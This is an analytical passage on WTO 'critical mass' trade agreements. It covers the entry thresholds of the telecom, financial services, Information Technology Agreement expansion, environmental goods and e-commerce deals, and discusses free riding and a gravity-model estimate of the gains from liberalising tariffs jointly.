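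Thirteen governments had still not accepted the protocol, among them Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, the Philippines and Poland. Spector put their combined share at 4 per cent of the world market. The other participants gave them until 31 July, relying on assurances from some of them that they would soon accept. Seven of the thirteen met the new deadline. Papua New Guinea accepted in 2002 and the Philippines in 2006, while the Dutch database lists no acceptance for Brazil, which had one of the ten largest telecommunications markets in 1995. Under MFN treatment, companies from all these countries could use the other participants' commitments even while their own governments had not accepted.

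### The Reference Paper

A right to enter a telephone market is worth little if the former monopoly refuses to connect a newcomer's calls or charges ruinous prices to connect them. Negotiators therefore drafted a short set of regulatory principles, the WTO's *Reference Paper* (1996), alongside the market-opening offers. The paper applies mainly to a "major supplier", a company that can materially affect the prices and supply other companies in the market face. A government that adopts the paper must make such a company connect competitors to its network at any technically feasible point, promptly and at rates based on cost. The government must also publish its licensing criteria, keep its regulator separate from every telephone company, and stop major suppliers from using profits from one service to undercut competitors in another.

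The Reference Paper binds a government only once that government copies it into its schedule as an "additional commitment", a category that GATS provides for measures other than market access and equal treatment. WTO panels can then enforce it like any other entry. In April 1996, 31 of the 48 governments with offers had included it. By February 1997, 57 of 69 had done so, some with modifications, and six more had made other regulatory commitments.

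No rule required a particular number of governments to adopt the paper, so critical mass was again a matter of judgement. It also worked somewhat differently for rules than for market access. A company from a country that had not adopted the paper could still demand fair connection terms in the countries that had, while its own government went on protecting the national monopoly. Governments outside the original group could free ride in this way, but they still had a reason to adopt the paper, because a country's own telephone users benefit when new companies can compete. Adlung and Mamdouh report that Morocco added the paper to its schedule later, and that Egypt and Honduras, which had taken no part in the talks, made telecommunications commitments on their own initiative. By 2016 more than 90 WTO members had the paper in their schedules, though some newer members had to make telecommunications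 commitments as a condition of entry.

Coverage is harder to measure for rules than for trade. India, Malaysia and the Philippines adopted only parts of the Reference Paper, and Brazil, Turkey and Venezuela promised to adopt it later. In *WTO Basic Telecom Agreement*, her testimony to Congress, US Trade Representative Barshefsky (1997) said that 65 countries with 93 per cent of the world market had bound themselves to regulatory principles. That total gives partial and postponed commitments the same weight as full adoption.

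### Financial services from 1995 to 1999

The financial services talks also continued after the Uruguay Round. The *Decision on Financial Services* gave members until six months after the WTO's founding to improve their commitments or withdraw them without compensating other members. The United States considered the other offers too weak and kept a broad exemption from MFN treatment, so that it could base foreign banks' and insurers' access to its market on how their home countries treated American firms. The remaining participants settled for an interim deal in July 1995, the Second Protocol, which contained no major advances.

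When talks resumed in 1997, the United States gave up or narrowed its exemption in return for better offers, and 70 governments reached agreement that December. It is unclear how much better the offers were. Raghavan (1999) argued in *Financial services accord misses deadline* that the United States had obtained as many openings in developing countries as it could, with help from the International Monetary Fund during the Asian financial crisis. Adlung and Mamdouh found little evidence that the commitments went beyond the access that countries already allowed. Both could be right, since a government that had recently opened its market under pressure could then have bound that opening at the WTO. The binding would still benefit foreign banks by making the opening harder to reverse.

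Financial services also had an optional rulebook, the Understanding on Commitments in Financial Services, which among other things commits governments not to add new restrictions. Nigeria and Sri Lanka were the only developing countries among the original participants to use it. Critical mass in market access therefore did not spread common rules as widely in financial services as it had in telecommunications.

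The Fifth Protocol required all 70 governments to accept it by 29 January 1999. If any missed that deadline, those that had accepted could decide on its entry into force within the next 30 days. Raghavan (1999) reported in *Financial services accord will miss a deadline* that only 23 had accepted with ten days left. Most of the others soon did so, but 18 still had not by mid-February, including Australia, Brazil and Luxembourg, one of Europe's main banking centres.

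Starting without the latecomers was risky because they could enforce the commitments of the governments that had accepted, while their own new commitments would not yet be binding. The Irish Times' *Date for opening up of financial markets agreed* reported both fears of this disadvantage and service industry lobbyists' wish to go ahead. On 15 February the 52 governments that had accepted decided to keep to the planned date of 1 March. The WTO newsletter *EC, US accept compromise on banana dispute* (1999) put these governments' share of the world market at more than 90 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for all 70.

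The latecomers had until 15 June to accept. They renewed a political promise that, until they accepted, they would take no measures that contradicted their schedules. Australia accepted in May 1999, Bolivia in 2002 and Brazil in 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Fifth Protocol to the General Agreement on Trade in Services*.

### Unanimity with a fallback, compared with a percentage

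Figures from the time make it possible to estimate the effect other entry rules would have had when the participants decided to start.

| Rule | Telecommunications, January 1998 | Financial services, February 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Every participant must accept | No start, 13 missing | No start, 18 missing |
| 90 per cent of the world market | No start, about 87 per cent | Too close to call |
| 80 per cent of the world market | Start | Start |
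| Those that have accepted decide | Started on 5 February | Started on 1 March |

The telecommunications estimate subtracts the latecomers' 4 per cent from the original 91. If the threshold had measured WTO members' revenue instead of the world's, coverage would have been about 92 per cent and the agreement could have started. In financial services, trade officials told Raghavan in early February that the governments that had accepted accounted for "nearly 90%" of world trade in the sector. Ten days later the WTO put the share at more than 90 per cent, although it counted slightly fewer governments. Under a strict 90 per cent rule, this small difference between rough estimates could have led to a legal dispute.

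The fallback avoided that problem because the participants could look at who was missing and decide whether it mattered. Unanimity alone would have let any absentee block the telecommunications agreement, even one as small as Dominica, and a percentage rule would have limited that power to large absentees. The fallback took the veto away from all absentees and left the decision to the governments that had accepted. Neither protocol specifies how they were to decide, but under the WTO's usual practice of consensus, any one of them could have refused to start without the absentees. American resistance delayed the telecommunications agreement in this way in January 1998, even though the United States had accepted on time.

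The disadvantage of a fallback is uncertainty, because governments that ratify under one depend on a later meeting, whereas under a percentage rule they know what will bring the agreement into force. The uncertainty was tolerable here because the late governments were few and mostly small, and nearly all the large markets had accepted. If the European Union or Japan had stayed out, the others could legally have brought the agreement into force but would have had little reason to do so.

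### Were these deals only leftovers?

Some observers doubt that these cases can serve as models. Adlung and Mamdouh trace the objection to Wolfe's 2009 article, *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor*. On this view the two protocols, like the Information Technology Agreement, dealt with issues left over from the Uruguay Round and did not disturb the overall balance of obligations. In a full trade round, a government may open its telephone market in exchange for lower foreign tariffs on its textiles. In a later agreement on a single sector, every important participant has to gain enough within that sector or be compensated elsewhere.

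This argument has considerable merit. Ministers had already agreed to hold the talks and set deadlines for them, and the results could be entered in the existing GATS schedules. Because MFN exemptions were still unsettled, the United States could make a threat that it would not have in a new sector. As Adlung and Mamdouh acknowledge, telecommunications also benefited from technical change unrelated to the round, which was making the old monopolies obsolete.

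The Uruguay Round left four sets of talks on market access in services unfinished: telecommunications, financial services, maritime transport and the temporary movement of workers. Governments suspended the maritime talks in 1996 without a result, and the talks on workers produced improved commitments from only six participants, counting the EU as one. All four had a mandate from the same round, so the mandate cannot explain why telecommunications and finance did better.

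Adlung and Mamdouh reply that there should still be room for agreements that leave no participant worse off, especially in services, where most countries' commitments remain modest. A later case partly supports them. Kurzy.cz's *New global rules to simplify trade in services enter into force* reports that members with 92 per cent of world services trade have brought into force common rules on licensing and authorisation. These rules came long after the Uruguay Round and, like the Reference Paper, concern regulation. Yet domestic regulation was one of the subjects GATS had set aside for further negotiation, so a strict sceptic could also call these rules a leftover. Adeyemi (2021), in *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO*, studied the telecommunications agreement, the Reference Paper and the financial services agreement as separate cases and concluded that the method may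 not suit every negotiation. The sceptics' objection is strongest against using the protocols to predict whether governments will make concessions in an entirely new field. It matters much less for the entry rules, since late ratification and disputed market shares can trouble an agreement whatever its origin.

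## The 2015 expansion of the Information Technology Agreement and the evidence on coverage

The product lists of the Information Technology Agreement stayed the same for almost twenty years because adding products required consensus. In 2015 some of the participants avoided that requirement by concluding a separate agreement with its own threshold. It abolished duties on 201 more products, including touch screens, video game consoles, satellite navigation equipment, medical scanners and a new generation of semiconductors. According to the WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products (ITA Expansion)* (2015), yearly trade in these products was about $1.3 trillion, a tenth of world trade in goods, and the participants accounted for about 90 per cent of it.

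Certain large markets had charged high duties, such as 14 per cent on game consoles and 35 per cent on video cameras. The WTO Secretariat estimated that 88 per cent of the participants' imports of the listed products would be duty-free from July 2016 and 95 per cent by 2019. Twenty-four participants, counting the European Union as one, represented 53 WTO members. The original agreement had 82 members by then, so many of them, including India, had stayed out of the expansion. The Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Nairobi Ministerial* notes that Turkey, one of the fourteen signatories of 1996, also stayed out. Exporters in both countries still benefit from the participants' zero duties.

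### The second 90 per cent threshold

The participants settled the product list in July 2015, but they did not yet have the coverage they needed. Paragraph 7 of their text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2016), required each of them to start cutting duties once the group had approved draft schedules representing "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in the products. The WTO Secretariat again calculated this share, using the most recent data. The 1996 text had set a date for the test and had let participants consider going ahead if they fell somewhat short. The 2015 text does neither, so the word "approximately" provides the only flexibility.

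China could have stopped the agreement alone, because coverage would not reach the threshold until the other negotiators had approved its revised schedule. Neuffer (2015), who attended the WTO's ministerial conference in Kenya as head of the American Semiconductor Industry Association, reports in *Nairobi Delivers ITA Expansion!* that they waited most of the week for it. They received the schedule on the afternoon of 16 December and approved it the same day. It contained technical corrections but no faster tariff cuts, so China gave up very little at the end. The Congressional Research Service reports that China kept phase-outs of up to seven years on about 40 per cent of the products.

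As in 1997, the threshold counted governments that had not finished their legal procedures at home. The first tariff cuts were due by 1 July 2016. China submitted its new commitments for inclusion in its WTO schedule only on 26 October, after its legislature ratified them, according to Inside Trade's *ITA expansion deal now six countries shy of full implementation* (2016). Six of the 24 participants had still not submitted theirs in early November.

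### China's worry about falling coverage

Neuffer reports that China also demanded an assurance in Nairobi that the participants would have an opportunity to discuss free riders if their share of trade later fell below critical mass. The other participants agreed to add words to this effect to their declaration. Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'* calls the added language non-binding. It commits the participants to hold discussions if the membership no longer represents a critical mass, but leaves the outcome open. The WTO's *Ministerial Statement on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015), which the participants issued the same day, does not mention critical mass.

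Coverage falls when outsiders' trade grows faster than participants' trade, even if no participant leaves. If participants' trade in a product stays at $90 billion while outsiders' trade grows from $10 billion to $30 billion, coverage drops from 90 to 75 per cent. China had good reason to take this risk seriously, because its own rise had shown how fast shares of the electronics trade can change. If production shifted similarly to India or Vietnam, neither of which joined the expansion, their exporters could sell duty-free in China while their governments kept duties on Chinese goods. The expansion also had less margin for a fall in coverage than the original agreement, which started at 92.5 per cent.

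The July text does not address a later fall in coverage, because its threshold, like the one in 1996, only determines whether the agreement takes effect. Participants must meet periodically to review the list of products, but they do not have to recalculate the share of trade covered. The zero duties stay in their schedules however other countries' trade changes. The negotiators could have made the agreement end automatically if coverage fell, but exporters would then have risked losing duty-free access because of shifts in trade that no government had chosen.

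A participant that wants to restore its duties has to use Article XXVIII of the GATT, which lets members modify or withdraw tariff concessions through set procedures that normally include negotiating compensation with the product's main suppliers. WTO members have begun 58 such negotiations since 1995, according to figures Third World Network reported in May 2026, so the procedure is usable in practice. But it is a poor answer to free riding, because the main supplier may be the free rider. If India became the main supplier of a product, China would have to offer it compensation even if India's free riding was the reason China wanted to restore the duty.

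### Winslett's four reasons for success

Winslett (2017), in *Critical Mass Agreements*, considers the expansion the most successful attempt at trade liberalisation under the WTO and a template for others. He gives four reasons. The talks had a narrow scope and were not part of a "single undertaking", a package that members must accept or reject whole. They included many but not all WTO members, focused on tariffs instead of non-tariff barriers such as technical standards, and avoided nationalistic opposition.

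The evidence is strongest for limiting the group of participants. India had helped stop the package of new products in 1998, but in 2015 it stayed out and the others went ahead. The emphasis on tariffs also fits the July text, which has a timetable for cutting duties but only a promise of more consultations on non-tariff barriers.

Negotiators argued at length over which products to cover, even though the agreement's scope was narrow. Six governments reopened the question in May 2012, according to Chochua and Iodice's *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (2026), and negotiators soon had a preliminary list of about 357 items. The talks stopped in July 2013 after China asked to remove about 100 products, according to ITIF's *Why Is China Scaling Back ITA Expansion Ambitions When It So Clearly* (2013), an article from a Washington think tank that favours the agreement. They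 stopped again that November. By then China had a list of about 140 sensitive products, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trade groups call on Premier Li to bring China back to tech*. It wanted to exclude 57 and phase out duties on the rest more slowly.

There is little sign of a public nationalistic campaign against the talks, but China's protection of its own industries, which could also count as nationalistic opposition, nearly ended them twice. Days before the Nairobi conference, Neuffer was still telling the South China Morning Post that China was the "only significant obstacle".

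Winslett's four conditions held equally in 2013, when the talks failed twice, and in 2015, when they succeeded, so something else must have changed. The most likely candidate is an understanding that Presidents Xi and Obama announced in Beijing in November 2014. In *Why WTO hi-tech tariff deal is a sign of hope for deadlocked*, Low credits this bilateral deal with ending the deadlock. The two countries' trade ministers referred to it again in a joint statement from Nairobi, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, and announced that they had agreed on the timing of their tariff cuts. Chochua and Iodice give much of the credit to Roberto Azevêdo, the WTO's Director-General, who in 2015 steered the negotiators towards products with broad support.

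The original agreement had also needed a settlement between the United States and the European Union, each of which had a large enough share of trade to block the deal. Winslett's template would be more useful if it included a fifth condition, a bargain among the largest traders.

### Measuring the gain from joint tariff cuts

Chochua and Iodice tested whether the participants gained more by cutting tariffs together than each would have gained by cutting them alone. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries. In this model, trade depends on what the exporter produces, what the importer spends, and how costly it is for the two to trade compared with their other options.

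Joint cuts could have an extra effect because of this comparison with other options. If only the United States abolishes its chip tariff, foreign sellers ship more chips there and push prices down, which offsets part of each seller's gain. If Europe and China abolish theirs too, sellers have better outlets elsewhere and ship less of that extra supply to the United States.

The data cover tariffs and trade from 2012 to 2019 for 50 participants and 176 other countries and territories. The agreement's products fall under 338 customs codes. For comparison, Chochua and Iodice chose 151 codes that ITIF and industry groups had proposed for a later expansion, reasoning that these were similar products the agreement happened not to cover. Imports of the two sets of products followed parallel paths before 2016.

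They then used a triple-difference design, which compares covered products with uncovered ones, participants with non-participants, and the years after the agreement with the years before. The design separates the agreement's effect from that of a worldwide boom in touch screens, which would raise imports in participating and non-participating countries alike, and from that of a boom in the Korean economy, which would raise Korean imports of covered and uncovered products alike.

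One difficulty is that an MFN tariff cut applies to all foreign suppliers equally. Gravity estimates usually compare one supplier with another, so they miss it. Chochua and Iodice therefore worked in two stages. They first estimated each country's "market access" for each product and year, which is roughly how much it imported beyond what its suppliers' strength and the costs particular to each pair of countries would explain. They then related changes in market access to three things:

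market access = −0.34 × ln(1 + applied tariff) + 0.14 × ln(1 + cut in the bound tariff) + 0.019 × participation + controls

The applied tariff is the rate importers pay. The bound tariff is the ceiling in the country's WTO schedule, and lowering it reduces the risk of a later increase even if the applied tariff stays the same. Participation equals one when the importer has joined, the agreement covers the product and the year is after 2015, and zero otherwise. The results below are these estimates multiplied by the average tariff cuts.

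| Source of the gain | Average change | Rise in market access | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower applied tariffs | 3.8 percentage points | 1.3 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Lower tariff ceilings | 7.9 percentage points | 1.1 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Joint liberalisation | Participation | 2.0 per cent | 46 per cent |
| All three | | 4.3 per cent | 100 per cent |

A separate year-by-year estimate shows a rise of about 3 per cent in 2016, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and of 6 to 8 per cent from 2017 onwards. This timing fits the agreement well, because the tariff cuts came in yearly steps from July 2016. Chochua and Iodice summarise the overall effect as 4 to 6 per cent.

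The 46 per cent attributed to joint liberalisation is less certain than the total because it is a remainder, which includes anything that participation added beyond the tariff changes, such as greater confidence among investors. Chochua and Iodice tested one alternative explanation, reduced paperwork when a duty is exactly zero, and found no significant effect.

They also simulated what would have happened if tariffs had stayed at their 2015 levels. Compared with that scenario, the agreement lowered participants' import prices for the covered products by 1.4 per cent on average and by about 2 per cent in 2019, while prices elsewhere hardly changed. In their conclusion, they attribute this to joint liberalisation alone, but the simulation also includes the direct effect of the tariff cuts. The simulation uses the same model, so it does not independently confirm the 46 per cent.

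### How the two-thirds figure arises

If joint liberalisation matters, the effect should grow with the number of countries that open their markets to a product. This normally can't be tested within one agreement, because all the participants cut duties on the same list of products. The expansion makes a test possible because it describes ten products in words rather than by customs code. Each government had to choose the codes for these products, and their choices differed. The United States classified polishing pads for semiconductor wafers as parts of chipmaking machines, the European Union and China classified them as technical textiles, and Canada listed both codes.

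As a result, the number of countries that opened a given code ranged from one to all fifty, with a median of four. Their share of world imports under the code ranged from less than 1 per cent to 100 per cent. Customs officials' habits seem to have caused most of these differences. This helps the test because governments were not choosing the codes where they expected trade to grow. The 191 codes that every participant opened also add some variation, because the participants' combined share of imports differs by product.

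In the preferred estimate, with *S* as the liberalising countries' share of world imports (leaving out the importer itself), the effect of participation apart from tariffs is:

effect = −0.129 + 0.254 × ln(1 + *S*)

The formula equals zero when *S* is about 0.66, which is the basis for the finding that spillovers turn positive at about two-thirds of world imports. It gives a loss of about 2.6 per cent at a share of 50 per cent, and gains of about 2 per cent at a share of 80 per cent and 3.4 per cent at 90 per cent.

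The formula leaves out the direct benefits of lower tariffs and ceilings, so the loss at 50 per cent does not mean that participants would have done better without an agreement. These benefits are worth about 2.3 per cent on the average cuts, and including them turns the total positive at a share of about 52 per cent.

The figure of 66 per cent is also uncertain. Chochua and Iodice give no margin of error for it, and the same calculation on several of their other estimates, such as those that exclude the United States and China or the six governments that reopened the talks, puts the turning point between 57 and 61 per cent. The general pattern is more robust, since the effect grows with the share of imports in all of these versions.

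A bigger worry is that when only four countries open a customs code, the reason may be that the product described in the agreement makes up very little of the trade under that code. Multi-component chips, for example, were spread over more than sixty codes. Opening such a code would have little effect on its total imports even if every country did it, which could explain part of the apparent benefit of larger groups. Chochua and Iodice allow for a general difference between the products described in words and the rest, and separately for codes that the agreement covers only in part, and their result holds in both cases. Neither check fully removes the problem, because its size varies from code to code among the products described in words.

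### What the finding means for the 80 per cent benchmark

Chochua and Iodice conclude that the usual benchmark of 80 per cent is high. Their estimate counts against one reason for requiring 80 per cent, the fear that a smaller group would gain nothing extra from acting together. But governments use the benchmark mainly to limit free riding, and the study does not measure how much free riding they will accept. Chochua and Iodice say that two-thirds "is not a legal or welfare benchmark".

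At a threshold of 66 per cent, outsiders could hold up to 34 per cent of the trade and still receive every concession. China was uneasy about free riders even with coverage at about 90 per cent. A lower threshold would also have weakened China's veto. The participants together held about 90 per cent of the trade, so a participant could have blocked the agreement by staying out only if its own share exceeded about 24 per cent. The United States and the European Union might still have refused to go ahead without China, because they would have opened their markets to Chinese exports and received nothing in return.

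The study's two-thirds figure comes from differences between products within a group of participants that, by the study's count, had about 82 per cent of world imports of the covered products in every year from 2012 to 2019. The study did not observe an agreement with two-thirds coverage, and an agreement that left out a whole large economy might work quite differently.

The 82 per cent figure is lower than the WTO Secretariat's estimate of about 90 per cent and would mean that the participants had clearly missed their threshold. Some of the gap may arise because the lower figure counts only imports, whereas the July text refers to "world trade" without saying how to combine imports and exports. Chochua and Iodice's list of participants also omits the United Kingdom, which belonged to the EU throughout the period. If their calculations follow the list, they wrongly use British trade as a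 comparison for the participants, and adding British imports would close part of the gap.

The two sources also differ on the size of the trade, which Chochua and Iodice put at nearly $2 trillion for 2015 and the WTO at $1.3 trillion. Chochua and Iodice count all trade under each customs code, even where the agreement covers only part of the code, while the WTO leaves out trade between EU countries and Hong Kong's re-exports. The choice between reasonable sets of figures could therefore decide whether an agreement close to its threshold meets it.

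### American tariffs on covered products

A participant's trade counts towards coverage whether or not it keeps its commitments, as the disputes over European and Indian duties had shown. American tariffs raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2018 the United States began to impose extra duties on Chinese goods, including semiconductors, under Section 301 of its Trade Act. The participants' share of world imports barely changed, at 82.9 per cent that year and 82.2 per cent the next, because Chochua and Iodice's calculation, like the agreement's own, includes American imports in full.

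In April 2025 the second Trump administration exempted computers, smartphones and semiconductors from its new "reciprocal" tariffs while it investigated chip imports on national security grounds. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 then put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced computing chips but exempted some, including those for American data centres.

The original agreement covered semiconductors, and the expansion's list includes processors, memories and the machines that make them. Participants promised to abolish both ordinary customs duties and "other duties and charges of any kind" on these products, so the commitment still applies to a tariff that is called a security measure or a surcharge. A US duty of 25 per cent exceeds the agreed ceiling of zero. To justify it under WTO law, the United States would have to renegotiate the commitment under Article XXVIII or rely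 on an exception, such as the GATT's exception for national security. Another member could challenge the duty before a WTO panel, but an appeal would leave the ruling without binding force, as it did in two of the cases against India.

None of this changes the coverage share. If participants account for 90 per cent of world imports, and one with 20 per cent puts duties on half of its imports, coverage stays at 90 per cent even though the share of world imports that participants admit duty-free falls to 80. According to Inside Trade, the promise that China obtained in Nairobi applies when the membership no longer represents a critical mass. The other participants would therefore have to meet and discuss the loss of coverage if the United States formally withdrew, but not if it remained a participant and raised its duties.

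## Environmental goods and electronic commerce: two later WTO negotiations

After the agreements of the 1990s, some observers wanted the WTO to use critical mass routinely. From 2014 to 2016, governments with about 90 per cent of trade in environmental goods tried to use it to abolish tariffs on those goods, but failed. In March 2026, 66 WTO members with about 70 per cent of world trade chose a different rule for an agreement on electronic commerce, which will take effect after 45 acceptances, regardless of how much the accepting governments trade.

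### The Warwick Commission's proposal

In 2007 the Warwick Commission, a group of mostly academics convened by the University of Warwick, reported on the state of the trading system. In the chapter *The management of Global trade*, the commissioners accepted that a government may fairly block a decision that would harm its vital interests, but they thought a veto less legitimate when its purpose was to stop others from moving ahead.

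The commissioners first considered replacing consensus with voting. Each WTO member has one vote, so countries with little trade could outvote those with most of it. The commissioners therefore discussed a double threshold, which would require support from a minimum number of countries and from countries with a set share of world trade or income. They rejected it for three reasons. Governments would struggle to agree on the percentages, and would have to agree again for each type of decision. Every vote would openly override some members. And voting was so contrary to WTO habits that members were unlikely to consider it.

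The commission recommended critical mass instead. A group of members could take on new obligations in a subject without waiting for the rest if the proposal met seven conditions. The proposal had to protect the existing balance of rights or clearly benefit the world as a whole. Its rules had to be binding and enforceable. Participants had to extend the benefits to all members, consider who might lose, and show that no other international body was clearly better suited to the task. Developing countries that wanted to join were to get technical help, and latecomers could join at any time on terms no harsher than the founders'.

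None of these conditions is a percentage. The commissioners expected the criteria for critical mass to emerge as members discussed each topic. This avoided the argument over numbers that had put them off weighted voting, but that argument was bound to return in any negotiation where participants worried about free riding.

The commissioners also conceded that a group negotiating on one subject has fewer ways to compensate those who lose from the result. *WTO Decision-Making for the Future* (Low 2012) nevertheless supported critical mass under certain conditions, partly because it would give governments less reason to take new subjects to regional trade agreements. WTO members have never adopted the proposal as a general rule.

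### Voluntary participation in the Doha Round

When the commission reported, the Doha Round of trade talks, which had begun in 2001, already included negotiations on abolishing tariffs in whole sectors. The commissioners expected these to rely on critical mass. Ministers had agreed in Hong Kong in 2005 that no member would have to join a sectoral deal.

The United States nevertheless pressed China, India and Brazil to join some of them, such as those covering chemicals and industrial machinery. American officials argued that the round's general formula for cutting tariffs would not open those three markets enough. The three governments replied that the formula already required enough of them and that participation was voluntary.

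Both positions were consistent with a critical-mass threshold. If China had a large enough share in chemicals to keep the threshold from being met, the others would need it to join but could not compel it. They would therefore have reason to press China to participate, and China would have reason to ask for something in return.

In the Doha Round, the sectoral talks were part of a single undertaking that also covered agriculture and services, so a dispute over chemicals could hold up the whole package. A separate negotiation might have settled it within the sector. Adlung and Mamdouh point out that the round's mandate allowed members to put early agreements into effect before the rest was finished, but that they seldom did so. In April 2011 the WTO's Director-General, Pascal Lamy, told members that they could not at that point bridge their differences over industrial tariffs.

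### Coverage in the environmental goods talks

The Doha mandate had also called for lower barriers to environmental goods. When the round stalled, members of the Asia-Pacific group APEC agreed in 2012 to reduce tariffs on 54 categories of these goods, including air filters and renewable energy equipment. In January 2014, 14 governments announced at Davos that they would build on that list. *The role of an environmental goods agreement* quotes their statement that the resulting agreement would take effect "once a critical mass of WTO members participates".

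The group grew to 18 participants representing 46 WTO members, including the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. Brazil and India stayed out. *Environmental Goods Agreement*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS based partly on interviews with people close to the talks, reports that the participants had roughly 90 per cent of trade in the products under negotiation. They planned an open agreement, so Indian and Brazilian exporters would have benefited too. India's Export-Import Bank said that India could free-ride, but noted that most buyers of India's environmental goods were in countries outside the talks.

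Participants never agreed on the threshold. Drafts contained both 80 and 90 per cent, and China favoured 90. Participants accounted for about 90 per cent of the trade, so a threshold of 90 could have let almost any of them stop the agreement by withdrawing, while a threshold of 80 would have given that power only to a participant with more than 10 per cent of the trade. CSIS concluded that the others could not have reached even 80 per cent without China, which implies that China's share was above 10 per cent.

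China also wanted to count imports as well as exports. Most participants preferred to count only exports, which CSIS describes as the Information Technology Agreement's model of 90 per cent of world exports. That agreement refers only to "world trade", so each side could have claimed it as a precedent. The choice mattered because of India. If participants had 90 per cent of exports but only 84 per cent of imports, they would pass a test based on exports, but their combined share would be 87 per cent and they would need another large importer to reach 90. CSIS reports that China's method would ultimately have compelled India to join, but India could still have refused and left the others without an agreement.

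In the information technology talks a year earlier, China had obtained only a promise to discuss any later fall in coverage. This time it proposed a snapback, which would let participants restore their tariffs if trade in the products between them fell below 70 per cent of the world total and a WTO member outside the agreement had at least 3 per cent. The second condition was probably aimed at India and Brazil, whose environmental industries were growing. A loss of coverage to dozens of small countries would not have triggered the snapback.

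The 70 per cent test was stricter than it looks if, as CSIS describes it, it counted only trade between participants. Suppose each country trades with others in proportion to their shares of world trade. If participants have 90 per cent of both exports and imports, trade between them is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent of the total. If they have 80 per cent of each, it is only 64 per cent. An agreement that started at the lower of the two proposed thresholds could therefore have met the first snapback condition on its first day.

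### Choosing the products

The coverage share depended on a list of products that participants were still negotiating. Environmental goods have no accepted definition, so each participant nominated products, and at one point the list had 411. By August 2016 the Australian chair had cut it to 304 tariff lines.

Customs codes made the choice harder. The negotiators worked with six-digit codes, which cover categories of goods regardless of their use. One category, for example, includes mufflers for both wind turbines and aircraft. Governments can limit a tariff cut to a narrower description within a code, but customs officials may interpret that description differently. In 2019 China still charged a 10 per cent tariff on a category of electric motors used in wind turbines, although APEC members had agreed to a ceiling of 5 per cent for that category. China considered that the commitment did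 not cover those motors, because its own customs description differed from APEC's.

The best-known dispute was over bicycles. They produce no emissions in use, and China, the world's largest bicycle manufacturer, wanted complete bicycles and all their parts on the list. The European industry employed about 90,000 people, and the EU had imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese bicycles since 1993. The agreement would not have removed those duties, which are separate from the ordinary tariff, but European manufacturers had depended on protection for over twenty years. Everyone CSIS interviewed named bicycles as the central issue in the collapse. A European negotiator told CSIS that the EU might have given way, particularly on parts, if China had been more flexible on other products.

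Besides the disagreements between China and Europe, Canada and New Zealand were at odds with Japan and Taiwan over timber, according to Fox News' *US, China, EU, others fail to reach environmental goods deal*. Musch and De Ville, in *Paradigms in the trade–climate nexus*, also refer to protectionist wrangling over the list.

### Why the talks broke down in December 2016

Ministers met in Geneva on 3 and 4 December 2016 to finish the agreement. Raja reports in *No deal at EGA talks, no date for resumption either* that the United States and the European Union, which chaired the meeting, proposed an expanded product list. China rejected it and offered a shorter list of about 231 products. According to CSIS, China had removed gas turbines, gas controls, certain electric motors and parts for solar panels.

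The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said that most countries could have accepted the chairs' list, but that China's list changed too much for delegations to deal with in a couple of hours. Fortune's *European Union and China Stumble on Bicycle Imports, Environmental Products* (2016) reports her complaint that China's list introduced "totally new elements" very late. She was not neutral, given Europe's position on bicycles, but Turkey's economy minister also complained that nobody had had time to study the list. In their joint statement, *Statement of Ambassador Michael Froman and Commissioner Cecilia Malmstrom* (Froman and Malmstrom, 2016), the chairs blamed nobody and sent participants home to consider their next steps. The talks have not resumed.

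Disagreement over which products to include therefore stopped the agreement that weekend. The participants already accounted for about 90 per cent of the trade, and neither Raja nor Malmström mentions a shortage of coverage. If ministers had agreed on a list, they would still have had to choose between the proposed thresholds of 80 and 90 per cent, but this would have been a much smaller problem because the group could meet either.

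The dispute over products ended the talks because the agreement had to meet a coverage threshold. If the dispute had been with a smaller participant, the others could have dropped the disputed goods or gone ahead without that participant. They could not do this with China, because they would have missed the threshold and given China, the largest free rider, access to their markets. In November 2014, an understanding between the Chinese and American presidents had helped break a similar deadlock over information technology. China and the EU needed a comparable bargain over bicycles in the environmental goods talks but never reached one.

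Donald Trump's election as US president between the last two rounds of talks made an agreement less likely. Some of the experts CSIS consulted believed that China deliberately blocked the agreement to avoid having to renegotiate it with the new administration. Others thought China had been hurrying to settle before the opportunity disappeared. China's late list is consistent with either explanation. Concern about free riding later hurt the chances of reviving the talks. Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, distrusted tariff cuts that outsiders would share and had no interest in restarting negotiations.

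The economic loss was probably modest. CSIS cites estimates that the agreement could have added $24 billion to trade in environmental goods, while Fortune put the exports it would have covered at more than $1 trillion. Participants' tariffs on the wider list already averaged 3.4 per cent. The higher tariffs were mostly in developing countries outside the talks, and participants had little reason to recruit these countries because the threshold was based on existing trade.

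### How the E-Commerce Agreement left the consensus route

The E-Commerce Agreement consists mainly of rules. Governments that join must accept electronic contracts and signatures as legally valid, subject to exceptions in their own laws, and put customs forms online. They also promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between people in participating countries. An annex on telecommunications closely follows the Reference Paper of 1996.

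Work on the electronic commerce agreement began in 2017. About 90 WTO members took part, and they finished the text in 2024. Its supporters wanted to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which holds exclusive agreements, but this required a consensus. They sought one in February and December 2025 and failed both times. India was one of the main opponents.

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 28 March 2026, 66 members decided to apply the Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves without waiting for its addition to Annex 4, which they still seek (*Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, 2026). The United States is not among them. Later reports give 67 participants, which is the total if the EU is counted as a member alongside its 27 states.

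The participants cannot use the WTO's machinery without consensus, so a temporary annex replaces it. They copied the WTO's procedures for settling disputes into the agreement and gave their own committee the role of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. Three arbitrators will hear appeals, because the WTO's Appellate Body cannot. If the membership adds the agreement to Annex 4, the ordinary WTO procedures will replace the temporary arrangements.

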